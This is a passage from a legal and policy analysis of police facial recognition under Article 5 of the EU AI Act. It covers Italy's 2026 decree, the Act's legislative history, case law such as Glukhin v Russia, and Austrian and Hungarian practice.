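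A planned terrorist attack is different, because preparing one is usually a crime in itself. The prosecutor's office in the district capital also handles terrorism investigations, so the prosecutor who approves the scan may already be directing an investigation into the people on the watchlist. The defence then fails, and the authorisation probably breaches EU law. Italy could avoid the problem by giving Article 8 requests to the judge who already decides those under Article 359-ter.

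The draft's notification rules are also loose. The police notify the Garante only after the judicial authority agrees, and that authority can twice delay the notification by three months for reasons of secrecy. The police may also combine several uses in one periodic notification. The Act requires notification of "each use", so a combined notice should at least list the uses separately.

### From the June draft to Decree 160

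Earlier in 2026, after a campaign by digital rights groups, Parliament had extended a moratorium on facial recognition in public places to the end of 2027, according to the Hermes Center (2026), one of those groups. The moratorium exempts police systems that the Garante approves, and the decree presumably prevails over it as the later and more specific law. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, argued that the draft's exceptions, ambiguities and weak controls could deprive the European safeguards of substance. Brussels then issued a warning, after which two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, argued in public for a week, according to Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*.

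The cabinet approved an amended version on 4 August. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reports deputy justice minister Francesco Paolo Sisto's reply that "nothing automatic" is left to artificial intelligence. According to Sisto and the news agencies, the police may compare faces only with a database built for the specific search, and must delete that database when the authorisation expires. This improves on the June draft, which required deletion if the police broke the rules or failed to get authorisation, but did not require them to delete the watchlist after a lawful search.

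The June draft already contained some of the other safeguards that the press presented as new. *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (il Giornale, 2026) lists a double check by prosecutor and judge and the deletion of images after seven days. The draft included the seven-day limit and required prosecutors to apply to a judge in criminal proceedings.

This probably also explains why press accounts disagree about who authorises a search. Il Post, citing the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, describes a prosecutor who decides alone, which matches Article 8. The "double check" matches Article 359-ter. Sisto told reporters that prosecutors and judges would have different roles but did not explain them. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), on the decree as published, refers only to the "judicial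 authority", which in Italian covers both prosecutors and judges. The two-route structure therefore most likely survived, but these accounts do not rule out a late change that gave a judge some role in preventive searches. The authoritative text is in the *Gazzetta Ufficiale*, no. 214 of 15 September.

The urgent procedure in criminal cases also seems to have survived. Cavalli (2026), in *Ecco il decreto 160*, objects that the police can identify people for twelve hours before a prosecutor hears of it, and for up to three days before a judge does. These match the time limits in the June version of Article 359-ter. The 24-hour deadline for reaching the judge is compatible with Article 5(3). It is less certain that a further 48 hours counts as the "short time" that *Prokuratuur* allows.

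The police may not be able to use these powers immediately. The June draft left the interior minister to set minimum accuracy standards and specify the technical information that must accompany each request, with no deadline. If the final decree kept that provision, an authoriser could reasonably refuse requests until the standards exist.

### Recording faces at the gate

Much of the dispute concerned Article 10 of the draft, on retrospective use. At places and events with public order concerns, such as football matches, cameras would record the facial biometrics of everyone who entered. The system would store this data for seven days with the name and seat number from each ticket. If someone then committed a crime, the police could compare the suspect's face with that database. The officer in charge would be responsible for the search, and Article 10 would not require authorisation from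 a prosecutor or judge.

Il Post reports that the cabinet amended the paragraph on this database, which it calls the most sensitive point of the article. The collection appears to have survived, since Cavalli complains that under the published decree the faces of people entering an event are kept for seven days. If so, it is hard to reconcile with the Court's case law on police biometrics. In C-205/21 the Court objected to the systematic collection of biometric data from everyone accused of an intentional offence, and most spectators at a match are not suspected of any offence. The government can reply that the data stay in a local database for a week and that the police search it only after a crime. These limits make the interference less severe but do not explain why the police need every spectator's biometrics when they could record ordinary video and extract a suspect's face afterwards.

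Article 10 may also allow live identification without the authorisation that Article 5 requires. The draft requires a long enough delay between recording and recognition that the search is not real-time, but it does not specify how long. Suppose a fan throws a flare in the twentieth minute and the police search the database for his face at half-time. He is still in the stadium, so by the Commission's rule of thumb the delay is probably not significant. The search would then count as real-time use, so the police would need prior authorisation and the offence would have to be listed in Annex II.

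## Do the exceptions themselves fail strict necessity?

The EU's data protection authorities, many civil society groups and, until late 2023, the European Parliament wanted a ban on live identification with no exceptions for the police. National governments wanted wider exceptions than the Act now contains.

### From proposal to compromise

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with a ban on live identification by police and three exceptions similar to today's. Two months later, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, rejected that approach. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in public, by anyone and for any purpose. They warned that the number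 of suspects would almost always be high enough to justify running such systems continuously.

Parliament took a more cautious line in a non-binding resolution of 6 October 2021, which passed by 377 votes to 248 with 62 abstentions. It called for a ban on police biometrics that lead to mass surveillance in public spaces. It asked only for a moratorium on facial recognition used to identify people, with an exception for identifying victims, until there was evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. On 14 June 2023 it went further and adopted a full ban on live identification by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, after rejecting attempts by the centre-right EPP group to restore exceptions.

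The Council, which represents the national governments, had argued in December 2022 that police strictly needed live identification for some tasks and should be allowed to use it for those.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live search for suspects | 32 offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | The same, plus other offences with a maximum of at least five years | Banned | 16 offences with a maximum of at least four years |
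| Live use against threats | Imminent threats to life or safety; terrorist attacks | Threats to life, health or critical infrastructure, even if not imminent; terrorist attacks | Banned | Imminent threats to life or safety; present or foreseeable terrorist attacks |
| Live use by private bodies for their own purposes | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Banned | Outside the ban |
| Retrospective use by police | High-risk | High-risk | Banned unless a court authorises a search over a serious crime already committed | High-risk, with authorisation before use or within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect |

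Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a three-day session in which police biometrics were among the hardest issues, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The compromise halved the Commission's list of offences, added the single-target rule and the impact assessment, and gave police 24 hours to request authorisation in urgent cases, for which the Commission had proposed no deadline. Parliament gave up its full ban and most of its restrictions on retrospective use, and accepted the exclusion of national security. In return it got bans on other practices, such as the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes a November 2023 draft that required a maximum sentence of at least five years,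 so the final text is looser on that point. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

Article 5 allows only strictly necessary searches, so a search that fails this test is already illegal. Critics who say the exceptions themselves fail must show either that no live search could pass, or that the safeguards will not stop searches that are not strictly necessary. One convincing example would refute the first claim, while the second depends on how police, judges and parliaments behave.

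### Scanning everyone to find one person

The argument that no search could pass is that the software makes a template of every face it captures, even when the police have a single target, so the interference is never targeted in its effects. The EDPB and EDPS saw a serious proportionality problem in processing an indiscriminate number of people, such as passengers in stations, to identify only a few. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *Remote biometric identification* (2023) that such systems eliminate anonymity in public. In *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France's police profiling*, it also reads the 2026 ruling on HW, the Paris demonstrator, as meaning that police can never collect biometrics systematically. That reading would appear to rule out live facial recognition, which by design processes every face within the camera's range.

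Discarding non-matches at once, as defenders say the software does, reduces the interference but does not remove it. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, cites the European Data Protection Board's guidance that biometric processing is a serious interference whatever the outcome of the match. In 2018, Germany's Constitutional Court similarly held that an automated number-plate check interferes with a driver's rights even when the system finds no match and immediately deletes the record. This reversed its ruling of ten years earlier, but the court still allowed such checks for sufficiently weighty purposes.

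A better reply is that the state also has a duty to the victim. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that when authorities know of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, they must take reasonable steps to protect that person. If a kidnapper is about to take a child through a station, scanning the other passengers for an hour may be such a step. The duty is a much stronger reason to search for victims or prevent imminent attacks than to search for someone who committed an armed robbery three years ago and threatens nobody now.

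The nearest EU precedent on screening everyone is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, case C-817/19). A Belgian human rights group challenged the system under which airlines send passenger records to the authorities, who automatically compare them with police databases and risk criteria. The Court of Justice upheld the underlying directive, but only by reading strict limits into it:

- The authorities may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel.
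- They may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under an alert.
- A human must review each match individually before the authorities act on it.
- A state may cover all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
- After six months, the authorities may keep only the data of passengers with an objective link to a risk.

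The Court accepted all this knowing that the system was often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, human review cleared at least five of every six people the automated comparison had flagged.

The judgment makes it hard to claim that screening innocent people always fails strict necessity. It even let the authorities keep everyone's records for six months, whereas a live camera system can delete a template within seconds. But passenger records contain names, itineraries and payment details, and the directive forbids processing sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the police could screen everyone's biometrics. Air passengers also expect to identify themselves, unlike people crossing a square.

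The case suggests that the Court would probably keep the exceptions in Article 5 and read them narrowly, for example by rejecting the Commission's view that police may put a whole terrorist group on a watchlist.

### Other methods and missing evidence

Critics also argue that police have less intrusive ways to find people and have not shown that live facial recognition works better. Parliament's 2021 resolution made empirical evidence a condition for lifting its proposed moratorium. The British results do not provide that evidence, because nobody has compared the cameras with the same number of hours of ordinary police work.

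Gikay (2026), responding to a British government consultation, objects that bans and moratoria prevent researchers from generating this evidence. He argues that regulation should rest on real-world use rather than untested academic theory. This is a fair point against a worldwide ban, but it is weaker as a defence of the EU's exceptions, since Britain already produces data from real streets and police can test detection rates with volunteers. The Court of Justice's case law also requires the authorities to demonstrate strict necessity, so a lack of evidence counts against the police.

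Still, the police only have to show that nothing less intrusive would work as well in the particular case, not that live facial recognition is better on average. Suppose they cannot trace a kidnapped four-year-old or the kidnapper by phone, but a witness heard the kidnapper mention a large station with twenty exits. Officers with photographs could easily miss the child in a rush-hour crowd. The search may then be strictly necessary even if cameras do no better than patrols in most other cases. The missing evidence matters more in a routine search for a fugitive, where police have days or weeks to try other methods.

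### How far the exceptions stretch

The offence list depends on national law for its definitions as well as its maximum sentences. In Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out that states define the listed offences differently. For example, some states include lack of consent in the definition of rape and others do not. They also note that Italy had not written the crimes under the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction into its criminal code. They worry, too, that police facing a terrorist threat may "target" people who are not formally suspected of anything.

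This variation is awkward for a regulation meant to apply uniformly, but it does not by itself show that a search is unnecessary. The word "foreseeable" is a bigger problem, because a terrorist attack is in some sense foreseeable in almost any large European city, and governments have already stretched similar language. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a state may order telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic data only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for a limited period. France issued a one-year order on that ground in October 2021 and renewed it in 2022 and 2023, turning an exception for temporary threats into a standing practice.

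Defenders answer that a judge or independent authority reviews each live search. This does differ from the French orders, which the prime minister issues for the whole country. A request that cites only the national threat level should fail that review.

How well the review works will depend on the people who carry it out. *Stronger awareness and resources needed for effective data protection in law enforcement* (2026), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, concludes that existing data protection rules will work well only if police, prosecutors and regulators get more training, more resources and clearer guidance. The agency was studying the Law Enforcement Directive, not Article 5, but the same police forces and prosecutors will write many of the requests for live searches. In Italy's preventive route, a prosecutor will probably also decide whether to approve them.

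### Exceptions that need permanent equipment

In June 2021 more than 170 organisations, including Access Now and Amnesty International, signed an open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition that enables mass surveillance. They argued that no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove the threat. Part of their concern is that police have to build the system before they can use an exception. To search for a kidnapped child within minutes, a force must already have bought the software, connected the cameras and trained its staff. Each further use then costs little, and there will always be another serious crime where the system might help.

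Giannini and Tas make a related argument about legitimacy, quoting a study that describes the Act as creating "a framework to allow for the widespread use" of these systems. Italy's experience partly supports this. The Garante rejected the Interior Ministry's live system because no law authorised it, and five years later the government modelled such a law on the Act's exceptions. But the ministry had wanted the system before the Act existed, and Italy could have passed a looser law if the EU had not legislated.

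Defenders of the exceptions can usefully compare them to wiretaps. Telephone networks can always be used to intercept anyone's calls, and most people accept this because a judge has to approve each interception. The comparison is imperfect because a wiretap records one suspect and the people who talk to him, whereas a live camera scans everyone nearby.

Case-by-case approval can also add up to year-round scanning of one place, a problem that is less obvious with wiretaps. Under the Italian draft, one authorisation can last 15 days. If police in a large city obtain 25 authorisations a year for the same station, each justified and for a different suspect, they can scan every passenger every day of the year. Article 5 does not expressly require the authority to consider earlier searches at the same place. The authority could still consider them, because the assessment includes the consequences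 for everyone concerned, and a commuter scanned every morning suffers more than one scanned once. An explicit limit on total scanning time would be safer.

The risk that a later parliament will extend the system is a good reason for legislators to refuse the exceptions. That argument would be much harder to make in court, where judges normally assess the interference that the present law permits.

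### Searching the recordings instead

Police can often identify the same person from a recording, so Parliament's opponents in 2023 did not have to win every argument about live use. The EDPB and EDPS had warned that retrospective identification at a political protest could deter people as much as live identification. Giannini and Tas suggest it may be more harmful, since police have more footage and more time, and a protester may fear identification months later. The Act nevertheless lets police identify a potential suspect from footage without authorisation, if the identification is based on objective facts linked to the offence.

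In March 2023, Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and later compared his picture with a central database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped because they found no wrongdoing. The man learned about the facial recognition only when he asked for his data. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, published by the digital rights group epicenter.works in July 2026, reported that the data protection authority had upheld the group's complaint on his behalf.

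The Austrian police had relied on a general provision on comparing identification data, which the legislature wrote for fingerprint records. The authority accepted the objections that this provision was not specific enough to authorise facial recognition and that the safeguards were only internal police measures when the law itself should have contained them. epicenter.works concludes that every search since 2020 that relied solely on this provision was unlawful. German data protection authorities had also argued in September 2024 that such intrusive measures need a specific legal basis, according to Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT's role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify*.

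Both sides can cite the decision. Police had searched faces for about six years on an inadequate legal basis, and the protester waited more than three years for a ruling. But the Law Enforcement Directive protected him without the AI Act. The decision was also based on the quality of the law, so Austria could pass a more detailed law in response. It does not establish that comparing a protester's photograph with a database can never be strictly necessary.

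Retrospective searches also differ in how many people's faces they process. The Vienna police compared a single face with existing records and did not have to scan the rest of the march. If they had instead looked for one man in a week of station recordings, the software would have made templates of everyone who passed, just as live facial recognition does. The Act's distinction between live and retrospective use does not reflect this difference.

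The national security exclusion is harder to assess, because the public rarely learns how intelligence services use such systems. A police force, however, cannot claim the exclusion for cameras that also look for drug traffickers.

These gaps weaken the ban but do not show that its exceptions are unnecessary. They are, however, an argument against some live searches. If police could find a suspect just as effectively by searching an hour of footage from one camera, they would not strictly need to scan the whole station live for two weeks.

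### Protesters, *Glukhin* and Hungary

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram and apparently used facial recognition to identify him. A week later they arrested him, apparently after using live cameras in the metro to find him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. In *Glukhin v Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It called the technology highly intrusive and held that using it against a peaceful protester did not meet a pressing social need.

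The judgment strongly supports keeping minor offences and peaceful protest outside any exception. It also supports the critics on retrospective use, because the Court objected to identifying Glukhin from the Telegram pictures as well as to tracking him live. It considered safeguards even more important for live use. But Glukhin's offence was trivial and he endangered nobody. The Court did not decide whether police may use live cameras to find a murderer, and it acknowledged that modern techniques are important for fighting serious crime.

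Hungary passed a law in March 2025 that comes much closer to the facts of *Glukhin*. Within 24 hours and without public consultation, parliament made attending a banned assembly an infraction and allowed police to use facial recognition for every kind of infraction, including jaywalking. The same amendments effectively banned Pride marches. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works. Police submit a still image, and the software compares it with templates made from official pictures, including those on identity cards, passports and driving licences. It returns the five closest matches, at least four of which must be wrong if they are all different people, and the police choose from them.

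None of the Act's three objectives covers attending a march, so if this is real-time use, it breaches Article 5. Simon and colleagues, who work for four civil liberties groups, argue that this is real-time use because, as they read the law, police at a demonstration can connect directly to the database and identify someone within moments. They had asked the police for information to confirm this. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality under the Act would depend on whether police used the software live or after the event. By the Commission's rule of thumb, a search made while the marchers are still in the street would be live, but it would be retrospective if officers went through the video the following week and sent the fines by post.

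Hungary would have trouble defending the law even then. Euronews reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, considered this use of facial recognition a clear breach of the GDPR regardless of the Act. Simon and colleagues instead place it under the Law Enforcement Directive, because Hungarian law treats infractions as criminal matters for data protection purposes. Their view seems better, and it means the strict necessity test applies. After *Glukhin*, it is difficult to see how identifying peaceful marchers could pass that test.

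The Budapest march went ahead in June 2025 with well over 100,000 people despite the threat of facial recognition, although nobody can count those who stayed away because of it. The police later said they would not fine participants.

The EU's response was slow. In March 2025, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* warned that inaction would encourage other states to follow Hungary. Civil society groups asked for interim measures, but the Commission had not replied when EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote about the ban. Groups also urged the Commission by letter to open infringement proceedings against Hungary, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

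The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) addressed protest again in a report on police use of remote biometric identification, published on 30 September 2026. It studied seven countries, according to Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*, and drew on interviews, a public survey and observations of police at work. In its summary, FRA accepts that the technology can help protect people from crime. It calls for defined purposes, independent oversight and impact assessments before any deployment, rather than the general ban the data protection authorities wanted in 2021. It also wants legal limits on identifying participants in peaceful assemblies. Article 5 has no separate rule for assemblies, so police may still scan a lawful march for a suspect in a listed crime if the search meets the ordinary conditions.
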